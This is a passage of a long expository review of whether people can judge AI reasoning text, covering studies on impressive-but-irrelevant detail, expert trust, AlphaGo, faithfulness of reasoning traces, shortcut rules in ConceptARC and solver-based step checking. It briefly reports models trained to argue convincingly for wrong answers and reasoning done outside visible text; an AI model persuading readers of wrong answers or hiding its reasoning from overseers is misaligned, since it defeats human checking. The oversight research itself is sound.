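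Students and mathematicians took about the same time, but eye tracking showed that they read differently. Students spent 55% of their time on formulas, and mathematicians 45%. Mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock interpret as working out the unstated reason why one line follows from another. A reader who doesn't do this will tend to miss omissions, the errors that crowd workers reported least often in the moral reasoning study. These students had taken two semesters of courses that involved proofs, so people without that training would probably do worse.

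### Equations and brain scans that add nothing

Even irrelevant specialist material can make a text more impressive. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to read two abstracts and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random. The sentence presented an equation as a model of "sequential effects", but the equation came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and its symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

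On average, people rated an abstract 4.7 points higher when it had the equation. The size of the effect depended on their field.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average gain from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |

The overall effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the medical group is too small to support much of a conclusion. The comparison between the two largest groups is more informative. Their averages differ by 7.9 points, with a standard error of about 3.3, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. General experience with research did not reduce the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100. Eriksson points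 out that the groups may differ in ways other than mathematical training, and the experiment used only one equation.

In the best-known study of this kind, *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues gave people descriptions of 18 psychological findings, each with a good or a bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another point of view. The bad one restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions of each explanation also said that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, a detail that explained nothing further.

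Adding irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations raised the ratings they got from 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class. It did not raise the ratings they got from 48 experts, who rated good explanations lower with the neuroscience than without it.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect*, repeated the study online with 430 people, ranging from those without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. They again found that adding neuroscience to explanations raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise, but they detected no difference between its effects on good and bad explanations. The neuroscience seems to have made explanations more appealing in general, not just the bad ones.

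Väth and colleagues also found that people barely distinguished good explanations from bad ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones explained nothing. Experts were not significantly better than others at telling them apart. That result is less certain, because only 84 participants had a doctorate or a more senior position in neuroscience or a related field, and an earlier study they cite found a much larger gap among experts (1.53 for good explanations and −0.66 for bad ones).

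The effect also varies between examples. Over more than a decade of classes, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of the finding about other people's knowledge. The neuroscience lowered their average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants did find a mild effect overall. It was stronger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was than when they rated how convincing it was or gave a jury verdict. So irrelevant technical detail probably makes readers somewhat more satisfied with a model's reasoning, but these studies don't show that it would often change their decisions.

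### Lectures that people enjoy

The "Dr. Fox" lecture is the most famous case of an audience apparently fooled by a fake expert, but it is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. According to EdCentral's *The Dr Fox Effect*, the audience in 1970 were psychologists and psychiatrists, and the lecture was titled "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The researchers had coached an actor to give an entertaining lecture full of double talk, invented words and contradictions. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published the results in 1973 in *The Doctor Fox Lecture*. Fifty-five people in three groups saw the lecture live or on video, and most of their answers to a short questionnaire were favourable.

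The researchers concluded that satisfaction may be "little more than the illusion of having learned", as quoted in Education Week (2014). But nobody took a test, and nobody saw a genuine lecture for comparison, so we can't tell whether the audience would have rated a real expert more highly. An experiment on planted errors would have the same problem if it included no sound texts.

Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to new audiences and again got favourable ratings. But when they asked viewers directly about learning, those who had enjoyed the lecture did not think they had learned much from it. This suggests that people can enjoy an empty lecture and still recognise that it was empty, if they are asked whether they learned from it.

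A stronger design varies content and delivery separately. Discover describes a follow-up in which 207 students watched lectures that differed in how much they covered and how expressive the lecturer was, then took a 26-item test. Students rated expressive lectures higher. When the lecturer was dull, they also rated lectures that covered more higher than those that covered less, but when the lecturer was expressive, their ratings did not reflect the difference in content. Expressive lecturers also raised test scores, so students' preference for them was not simply a mistake.

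Universities have much more data on whether students' ratings reflect what they learn. The most useful data comes from large courses in which several teachers take separate groups of students through the same syllabus and exam. Researchers can check whether the groups that rate their teacher highly also do better in the exam. In a 1981 meta-analysis of such courses, Cohen put the correlation at 0.43, which would mean that ratings account for about 18% of the variation in results. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness*, found that most of this correlation came from small studies, and that large ones showed little or none. When they combined all the available studies and adjusted for this pattern, ratings had no significant relationship with learning.

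Students may still be able to recognise a hopeless teacher. Groups that share a syllabus, a textbook and an exam may all learn about the same amount, leaving little difference for ratings to measure. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat readers' satisfaction with a model's reasoning as a measure of its quality, even with thousands of ratings. More ratings reduce random error, but they still measure satisfaction.

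### Skilled people outside their field

All these experiments asked people to judge something on the spot, but a careful reader of a model's reasoning could look things up. The benchmark paper *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do when they can. Specialists wrote multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field then answered them, as did skilled people from other fields, most of whom had or were pursuing doctorates. The outsiders could use the whole web, apart from AI assistants, and spent over half an hour per question on average.

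The specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%. Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored about 25%, and the outsiders did only nine points better despite their intelligence, research skills, time and a search engine. The researchers wanted questions that outsiders would get wrong, and paid question writers extra for them, in order to study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The outsiders' score is therefore not typical of specialist questions in general.

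The outsiders also had to find the answers themselves, without anyone's reasoning to read. Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. A worked solution might have led them to the fact they needed or to a wrong answer. A summary of the reasoning did not help people in the LSAT study, but those problems needed no specialist knowledge.

### How a novice can choose between experts

If non-specialists can't assess specialist work directly, they can still have good reasons to trust one specialist over another. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, considers a novice who faces two experts who disagree. He identifies five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

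- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman doubts that novices can judge experts' arguments well. Many of the premises are esoteric, so only specialists can tell whether they are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. A novice may still notice indirect signs, such as one expert answering every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. These signs are some evidence of expertise if the better-informed expert usually argues better. But RLHF can train a model to argue well for wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues found, so the connection between knowledge and good argument is weaker for model output.

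Agreement counts only if it is at least partly independent. Suppose an expert has endorsed a claim, and a second expert now endorses it too. The second endorsement adds support only if

P(second endorses | first endorses, claim true) > P(second endorses | first endorses, claim false)

If a second expert always repeats the first, the second endorsement adds nothing, because it would follow the first whether the claim was true or false. Suppose each expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and the claim starts with even odds. One endorsement raises its probability to 80%. A second, fully independent endorsement raises it to 94%, but one from an expert who always repeats the first leaves it at 80%. Asking a model the same question a hundred times can produce a hundred endorsements, but they will mostly repeat the model's usual mistakes.

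A model's nearest equivalent to credentials is its benchmark scores. Like a medical degree, a high score is some evidence of the general quality of a model's work, but little evidence about a particular step. A model's interests are harder to compare with a human expert's. It has no salary or career to protect, but its training may have rewarded it for pleasing readers, which would bias it. Its developer also has a commercial interest in appearing reliable.

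Goldman considers track records the most promising evidence, because a statement that only an expert could assess when it was made can later become easy for anyone to check. A novice can't verify an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse but can go outside on the day and look. If the astronomer has often been right before, the novice has reason to trust the next prediction. The same approach works for models, but only on questions whose answers someone can eventually check. Even then, the record covers the answers and not the steps, since invalid reasoning can lead to a correct answer.

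### Games, where the score is independent

Go and chess provide clear track records. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Its 37th move in the second game was on the fifth line from the edge, farther in than convention favoured. The move baffled professional commentators, and some at first thought it was a mistake. DeepMind later reported that AlphaGo had calculated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game and took the match 4–1, and many professionals came to admire the move.

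The result of the game is only weak evidence that move 37 was good, although people often cite the move as proof that experts can mistake brilliance for error. If a program with a 95% chance of winning makes a poor move that lowers its chance to 90%, it will still probably win, and the move may look inspired afterwards. Judging a single move requires comparing how often the program wins after that move with how often it wins after the alternatives.

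AlphaGo also played strange moves in the fourth game, after Lee had found an unexpected reply. Those moves were bad, and Lee won. A move that makes no sense to professionals may be better than anything they would have considered, or it may be a blunder, and they can't tell which from its strangeness alone.

Experts can sometimes learn why such moves make sense. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess only by playing against itself. For each position, its network produces long lists of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it examined and rejected. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.

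They then kept only the concepts that were teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of the network chose better moves after training on positions that illustrated it, and new if AlphaZero's games contained something that human games did not.

Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles and the lines of play it had considered, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better the second time, though they had received no explanation in words.

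The study had only four players and a small number of puzzles, and no group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so it can't establish how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. The puzzles also counted AlphaZero's choice as the right answer, which is reasonable in chess because the program's results against other strong players support its judgement. In a legal argument or a medical diagnosis, a puzzle like this would test only whether people had learned to agree with the model.

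The study suggests that even the best chess players in the world can find a move senseless at first and later make sense of it. A rule that rejected every move grandmasters found senseless would have excluded the material they later learned from.

### Judgement that cannot be written out

Jan Kulveit, a researcher on AI risk, uses the Go program AlphaGo to argue that some good judgement can't be made legible. One part of the program searched through possible sequences of moves. Anyone can inspect a sequence and see, for example, that if White plays here, Black replies there and White loses the corner. The other part, a neural network, estimated how promising each position was. It based its estimates on what it had learned from a huge number of games, which no short list of reasons could convey.

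Kulveit imagines a version of AlphaGo altered to explain its evaluations. It picks a few sequences of moves that happen to agree with the network's estimate of the position and presents them as the reason for that estimate. A reader might find them convincing, but would gain only a superficial idea of why the program valued the position as it did. Every sequence could be legal and every reply sensible, so the explanation would pass a line-by-line check.

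Kulveit thinks human experts often reach a conclusion through long experience and then produce an argument for it, which may have played little part in reaching it. If a critic refutes the argument, the expert may keep the conclusion, which shows that the argument was never the real reason for it. Or the expert may give it up, discarding a well-trained judgement because of a weak defence. Kulveit expects strong demands for explicit reasoning to make both problems worse. He also expects them to make people perform worse, as a Go master would if restricted to the moves that are easiest to justify.

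His remedy is to be open about where a judgement comes from. In his example, someone is asked why a friend shouldn't adopt a particular system for organising tasks. Instead of citing flimsy studies, they could say that their feeling is based on experience with about a hundred similar people, and that such feelings have been right more than half the time. This gives the listener something close to Goldman's track record to weigh.

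The argument is persuasive when experts have a track record to report. Go masters win or lose, and their intuitions improve as a result. An expert whose predictions nobody has scored may also have strong intuitions, but the advice to trust them then shields wrong intuitions as easily as right ones. Kulveit himself thinks that society as a whole would benefit from somewhat more transparent reasoning.

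The argument implies that how well a language model explains an answer is weaker evidence of whether the answer is right than it seems. It doesn't settle how much of a model's judgement is hidden. AlphaGo's network estimated the value of positions without writing anything, whereas a language model can write down intermediate results and read them back. Doing a calculation with many dependent steps is more like AlphaGo's search, while judging which of two proof strategies looks promising is more like the network's estimate.

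### When the author does not understand the paper

Readers of specialist work have usually been able to assume that its author understood it. STOC, a leading annual conference on theoretical computer science, no longer makes that assumption. *Explaining the New Policies* justifies the conference's new rules for 2027 on the grounds that people can now use AI tools to produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems, the field or why anyone cares about them. The organisers worry that such authors will be unable to answer basic questions about their own results.

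The organisers also worry about the number of submissions. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665.

After what they call intense debates, the 99 members of the programme committee voted for several changes, which they describe as experiments. Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Papers are public and carry their authors' names from the start, so that authors risk their reputations by submitting unfinished or mistaken work. Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose how, and reviewers should use them to support their own judgement, not replace it.

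The most unusual rule, which concerns understanding, requires each paper to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides but require a person to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, and it can't supply a proof that the paper lacks. However, they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

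This rule would be a bad test of correctness. A theorem can be true even if its author can't explain it, and a computer may already have checked the proof. A fluent author can also give a good talk about a flawed proof. But the organisers are trying to select partly for human understanding, because they want researchers to learn from each other at the conference. A speaker who can't answer questions contributes little to that, even if the paper is right.

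The design also avoids some weaknesses of the Dr. Fox lecture, because the viewers are experts who have the full paper and instructions to ignore production quality. It is too early to say how well the rules work, because STOC will not send authors its decisions until February 2027.

### How far the comparison with human experts goes

The experiments apply best to AI reasoning that the reader lacks the expertise to judge. Someone who checks the triangle problem could probably have solved it, unlike a layperson reading a research paper. A single text can also contain some steps the reader can judge and others they can't. A reader may be able to confirm every calculation in a medical argument without knowing whether the formula was the right one to use, much as the undergraduates checked the algebra in a proof of the wrong claim.

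The comparison between human specialists and AI models is weaker when we consider what each has at stake. A mathematician who publishes a false proof loses standing with colleagues, who will read the next one more suspiciously. This gives experts a reason to check their work and admit doubt, even when their audience can't spot the errors. A model has no comparable reason unless its training supplies one. Its developer has a reputation to protect, but that reputation depends on millions of outputs, so a single false step has little effect on it.

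Human experts also reason in ways that other people partly share. A doctor who writes "the fever rules this out" has probably considered the fever, and a colleague who trained on similar cases can guess what else the doctor had in mind. Even specialists can't safely read a model's reasoning this way, because a sentence can affect what the model writes next for reasons unrelated to the sentence's meaning.

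In other respects, a model is much easier to test than an expert. A doctor who has given a diagnosis will remember it, so asking again tells us little about how firm the judgement was. A researcher can clear a model's context and ask it the same question a thousand times. They can also change one number in the patient's history, or delete a reasoning step, and see whether the diagnosis changes. If they have access to the model's internal workings, they can look for the patterns behind a judgement, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero.

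Ordinary readers can do only some of this. They can ask a commercial model the same question several times, but they usually can't see its raw reasoning, let alone edit it or look inside the network. A model's track record is also harder to rely on than a surgeon's, because the developer can replace the model at any time, and the new version may have different weaknesses under the same name.

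## Whether human reasoning is the right yardstick

People tend to judge a model's reasoning by how much it resembles good human reasoning. Some researchers object that this makes capable models look incompetent, while others object that it leads people to mistake unreliable text for thought. Good arguments also support keeping a human standard, at least for some purposes.

### Two ways to underrate a model

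In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) start from the distinction between performance and competence. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets the standard for a task, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while a nervous student may fail despite having it. They think researchers are quick to suspect that a model has succeeded without competence, but rarely consider that a model may have failed despite having it.

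Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a model's failure on a task always shows that it lacks the competence the task is supposed to measure. For example, a researcher could test whether a model is sensitive to grammar by asking it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gives better results, because the model doesn't also have to produce an explicit judgement about grammar.

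Unequal test conditions can have the same effect. In one study, people did better than models on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a model's method can't be general if it differs from the human one, even when the model does as well as people. Someone might add 47 and 38 by adding the units and carrying the one, or by adding 40 to 47 and taking away 2. A model might use a method that no person would think of. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by whether it works for new numbers. A table of memorised sums would fail this test, but an unfamiliar algorithm could pass it.

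An obvious argument for using human reasoning as the yardstick is that humans are the only undisputed example of reasoning in language, and models learned from human text. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin with human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. If the definition of an ability includes how human brains carry it out, no model can have that ability, and there is no point in running experiments to test for it.

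The argument about auxiliary factors could excuse almost any failure, so it needs a test. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute over letter puzzles, such as "If ABC becomes ABD, what does MNO become?" Models do worse when researchers shuffle the alphabet, and critics take this as a sign that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Defenders reply that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models do badly. If a model solves the shuffled puzzles once it has a tool for counting, the defenders are probably right.

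### The case against treating the text as thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that calling reasoning text "thinking" makes people trust models too much and misdirects research. They ask whether the text leads to the solution by any logic that a reader could follow, so a strange but valid derivation would satisfy them. The charge of mechanistic chauvinism therefore doesn't apply to their argument, which doesn't require models to reason like humans.

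Much of Kambhampati and colleagues' evidence comes from their own experiments with corrupted reasoning text. They also cite work by others in which a small model improved at mathematics after training on solutions full of wrong calculations. The length of reasoning text can also be misleading. DeepSeek took the growing length of its R1 model's text during training as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues trained a small model on complicated mazes and then gave it grids with no walls near the start or the goal. A search algorithm would need very few steps on these grids, but the model often wrote extremely long records, in many cases until it ran out of space, so length was a poor measure of problem difficulty for this model.

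They also reject DeepSeek's claim that R1 has "aha moments". They argue that a model has no lasting internal state that could suddenly change, because only the text carries over from one token to the next. But the model's computation may still have detected a mistake in the text, making "aha" more likely.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) labelled texts in which a model changed its approach partway through. In the largest set of mathematics results, one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was 26% accurate on a second pass when its first pass had contained such a change, and 67% accurate when it had not. Models probably change their approach more often on hard problems, so the changes may not be what lowers accuracy. But a reader who took a change of approach by this model as a sign of insight would usually have been wrong.

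Kambhampati and colleagues give a formal version of the idea that the text works like an addition to the prompt. If T is the task and PA is the added text, the addition is worth having when

P(the model solves T given T + PA) > P(the model solves T given T alone)

This condition does not require PA to make sense to anyone. They report that an early version of R1 gave less accurate answers after DeepSeek retrained it to write its reasoning in readable English instead of a mixture of English and Chinese. They would let developers optimise the text for accuracy alone, even if it stopped looking like language.

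Kambhampati and colleagues propose verifying a model's solution instead of reading its reasoning text. If a model answers that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to check, however the model found them. The researchers want a program or a third party to check solutions that users can't check themselves. They describe a study of such users in which showing the reasoning text, or a summary of it, made people more likely to accept wrong answers than showing the answer alone.

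This advice works best when checking a solution is much easier than finding one. It applies less well to a diagnosis or a legal opinion, which no program can confirm. Steps still need checking when the solution is itself a series of steps, as in a proof. Kambhampati and colleagues would have a checker go through the finished proof and ignore the working that came before it.

### Whether the criticism is out of date

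In July 2026, Quanta Magazine published a reply from Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who dismissed critical papers from the previous summer and called results from Apple "wrong". He attributed them to a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models, and said models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), an Apple paper by Mehrdad Farajtabar and colleagues, tested models on puzzles of controlled difficulty. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain complexity. The models wrote more as the puzzles became harder, up to a point, then wrote less even though they had room for more. According to The Decoder, a Spanish team later repeated and extended the study and confirmed that models of the time struggled with complex puzzles.

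*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that one of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the 10-disc puzzle about 90% of the time and the 15-disc puzzle about 4% of the time. Accuracy can therefore collapse even when a model has learned the method. Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to consider this kind of possibility. Compounding errors wouldn't explain why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles.

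Bubeck gave no new puzzle results, but he is right that findings about what models can't do go out of date quickly. Kambhampati doesn't dispute successes such as OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem. He told the magazine that the Apple study had found the limit of the step-following those models learned in training, and newer models have pushed that limit further.

Bubeck's reply doesn't address the case against reading the text as thought. The Apple results mainly concern whether models reach correct answers, whereas the maze experiments test whether the text has to be valid for the answers to be correct. A model can become much better at solving problems without its text becoming a better guide to how it solves them. The maze experiments are also limited because most of the models were very small.

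### Imitating reasoning as a way of reasoning

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to explain their successes away. Kempt and Lavie (2026) defend this attitude philosophically in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. On this definition, a system reasons if it imitates the way people think through a problem and uses its own output to correct itself and continue. They consider understanding useful but not necessary for reasoning.

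Kempt and Lavie point out that people also learn much of their reasoning by copying others. Children pick up ways of solving problems long before they can explain why those methods work, and adults use rules of thumb they couldn't justify. Comparing a model with Aristotle or Newton sets a standard that most people would fail. Kempt and Lavie would ask whether a model's reasoning is "human-level" rather than "human-like".

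They agree with the critics that models lack common sense and any grounding in the physical world, that one wrong step can spoil everything after it, and that unusual inputs easily cause models to make mistakes. They also find little reason to believe that the text describes the model's internal computation, and on this they largely agree with Kambhampati and colleagues.

The two papers differ more over the word "reasoning" than over what models do. But Kempt and Lavie's argument assumes that models produce the answer by imitating the steps. The small maze model also solved problems, but it wrote out a search of the wrong maze before giving the right path, and its steps had nothing to do with the solution. If that counts as reasoning, knowing that a model reasons doesn't help us tell whether its steps are worth reading.

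### Rules that fit the examples but miss the idea

Right answers can also come from ideas that won't work on other problems, which is the best argument for keeping a human standard. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 480 puzzles from ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use simple ideas such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom".

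Three models from 2025 received the grids as tables of digits, in which each digit stood for a colour. Their answers had to include both the new grid and the rule in words, so the rules judged here are not taken from the models' reasoning text. The researchers judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or didn't fit them. The table shows how often each solver's grid was correct, and what kind of rule came with the correct grids.

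| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Rule that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

The last three figures for people leave out the 19% of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. People also saw pictures instead of digits, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they were given digits.

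In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to take the least common values, sort them by number and return the second smallest. Suppose the grid is a row of three colours with the codes 3, 5 and 8. The middle colour is 5, which is also the second smallest number, so the rule gives the right answer. If the first two colours swap places, the middle colour is 3, but the rule still gives 5. The rule depends on which number happens to stand for which colour, so it will often fail on a new grid.

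The new grid in each puzzle is already a modest test of this. The study's percentages imply that o3's grid was correct about 96% of the time when it gave the intended rule, and about 55% of the time when it gave an unintended rule that fitted every example. For Gemini the figures were 95% and 54%, and for Claude 77% and 36%. Some of the difference may arise because hard puzzles lead to both unintended rules and wrong grids.

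A smaller experiment replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&", which leaves the logic of the puzzles unchanged. On the original ARC puzzles, which are harder than ConceptARC, accuracy for the newer GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. Beger and colleagues suspect that the model had adapted to the digits during training. The symbols may also be harder for the model to process, a difficulty separate from the reasoning being tested.

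The study also found that accuracy on the grids can understate a model's competence. When o3 saw the puzzles as pictures, it gave the intended rule for 40.0% of them but a correct grid for only 29.2%. It often identified the right rule but misread the size of the grid or the position of an object.

"Unintended" is a broad category, however. For one puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touched an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues treat this as a substitute for the idea of containment. The rule would fail on a thick magenta object, whose middle cells touch no empty space. But "connected to the edge" is a general way to define "outside", and applying the test to whole objects would fix the problem. Marking this rule down in the same way as one that depends on colour codes comes close to mechanistic chauvinism. It would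 be fairer to test each rule on many new grids.

There are other reasons for caution. Annotators who independently classified the same rules agreed on about 85% of them. When a model tried the same puzzle three times, all three of its rules fell into the same category only a little over half the time. The model's grid matched its stated rule more than 90% of the time, but this doesn't show that the model used the rule to produce the grid.

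In these puzzles, the designer's idea also decides which answer is correct. Many rules fit any small set of examples, and an unintended rule gives the wrong answer for the next grid only because the designer had a different rule in mind. A human standard is therefore appropriate when a user shows a model a few examples and wants it to continue the same way. It is less appropriate in science, where a pattern that no person would have thought of may be correct. Beger and colleagues themselves cite the discovery of new patterns in protein sequences as a case where non-human reasoning may be desirable.

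### The case for judging written steps

Nwadike and colleagues also think a correct answer is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model may have recalled it or completed a familiar pattern. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some type may have to reason about the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may need little more than habit to solve the next.

One definition of reasoning is a search in which each result affects what to try next and when to stop. A simple example is finding the factors of 8,051 by trying one prime after another. Nobody can say in advance how many divisions it will take, and the search ends when 83 divides the number exactly. The answer alone, 83 × 97, could come from this search or from memory, but an outsider can at least check a written record of the divisions.

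Kambhampati and colleagues would reply that the record may have nothing to do with how the model found the answer. Nwadike and colleagues accept this possibility but treat it as a problem to solve. They cite training methods that make a model's answers depend more on its written steps and also improve its results on standard mathematics tests. The two groups disagree about the facts here, because Kambhampati and colleagues expect that making the text readable will reduce accuracy. Who is right may depend on whether developers train the model to rely on its steps or only to write in a readable style.

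Written steps can be judged by standards other than human ones. Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks, and they count computer code and records of tool use among the steps.

Their approach does require that the important steps appear in the text. They argue that models will continue to need to write these steps out because designs that run efficiently on modern hardware limit how much step-by-step work a model can do internally. That limit may be loosening. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work partly outside the usual sequence of written steps. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that refines its internal state in repeated passes. With more passes, its answer to a common-sense question changed from wrong to right, but the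 extra work was not visible in the text.

### What a human reader is needed for

Most of these authors agree that writing out text helps models, that the text may not describe the model's computation, and that a correct answer can have a bad basis. They disagree about how much the content of the text matters in the newest models, but experiments could settle that. Much of their remaining disagreement arises because they want different things from the text.

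Someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right doesn't need the reasoning to look human. Any feature of the text is worth using if it separates right answers from wrong ones, and a program can measure how well it does so. Signs of sound reasoning may be among these features. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning-trained models with ordinary ones and found that both were 96–99% accurate when their texts contained no detected failures. A detector influenced by the wrong answer itself would produce a similar pattern. The paper also found that the habits reasoning training had strengthened most were not the ones that best predicted success, so a text can look more thoughtful without being more likely to be right.

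Predicting how a model will do on new problems requires testing it on new problems, preferably ones that differ in ways that shouldn't matter, like the swapped colours. People have to decide which differences shouldn't matter, because that depends on what they want the model to do, but they don't have to find its method natural. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that he wants systems to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls it reasoning.

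Explaining how a model reached its answer takes experiments on the model. People need to be able to understand the explanation, but they are poor judges of whether it is accurate. If the model's method is unusual, an accurate explanation may seem less natural to them than a false one.

A human reader is essential when the purpose is to justify an answer to people. If a model helps to refuse someone a benefit, that person needs a reason that they can compare with their own circumstances and challenge. The reason must be understandable, valid and faithful to how the decision was made. A convincing reason that played no part in the decision would lead them to challenge the wrong thing. However, the justification can be a separate document, so the model's working doesn't have to be readable.

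Human understanding also matters when a model acts. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude tool calls, the instructions a model sends to other software, from their argument because these have effects outside the model and may be irreversible. The software that receives a tool call must be able to process it. If a person has to approve the action first, that person must also be able to understand the call, whatever the model wrote before it.

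## Checking steps by formal logic

A program can test whether a step follows from its premises, and the result doesn't depend on whether the step looks sensible to anyone. A set of premises S entails a conclusion c, which logicians write as S ⊨ c, when c is true in every possible situation that makes all of S true. In logic, a situation that makes a set of statements true is called a model of the set, which has nothing to do with language models. One situation in which S is true and c is false is enough to break the entailment. So

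S ⊨ c exactly when S ∪ {¬c} has no model

where ¬c means "not c". To check a step, a program called a solver adds the denial of the step to its premises and looks for a situation that satisfies them all. If there is none, the step passes.

### A worked example

Ansari and Liza, whose audit of human solutions used this test, illustrate it with a problem about computer monitors. Three of its premises are:

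- LG34 is a monitor in the lab.
- Every monitor in the lab costs less than its original price.
- Every monitor that costs less than its original price has a resolution of 1080p.

The human solution has two steps. It uses the first two premises to conclude that LG34 costs less than its original price, and then uses the third premise to conclude that LG34 has a resolution of 1080p.

A language model first translates each step into a formula, such as Discounted(LG34) or 1080p(LG34), using only terms that already appear in the formal version of the problem. Ansari and Liza told the model to keep any mistakes, because correcting a bad step during translation would let it pass the check.

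For the first step, the solver receives three statements:

- LabMonitor(LG34)
- for every x, LabMonitor(x) → Discounted(x)
- ¬Discounted(LG34)

The first two statements imply that LG34 is discounted, and the third contradicts this. The three can't all be true, so the step passes. The second step passes in the same way, because if every discounted monitor has a 1080p resolution, LG34 can't be discounted without having one.

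If the writer had cited only the rule about lab monitors for the first step, the solver would find a situation in which LG34 is not in the lab and sells at full price. The step would fail because a solver, unlike a human reader, doesn't fill in premises the writer left out.

Contradictory premises would let any conclusion pass. If S says both that LG34 is discounted and that it isn't, no situation makes S true, so S together with ¬c has no model, whatever c is. Ansari and Liza therefore test the premises alone first. If the premises have no model, they mark the step as vacuous instead of counting it as a pass. Otherwise, an AI that contradicted itself early in a long text could have every later step approved.

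A solver can also fail to reach a verdict, because no program can settle every question in first-order logic, the formal language used here. In this study, the solver Z3 answered every query within its five-second limit. Translation was a greater obstacle, since it produced usable formulas for only 1,371 of the 1,514 human steps (91%).

### Applying solvers to a model's reasoning

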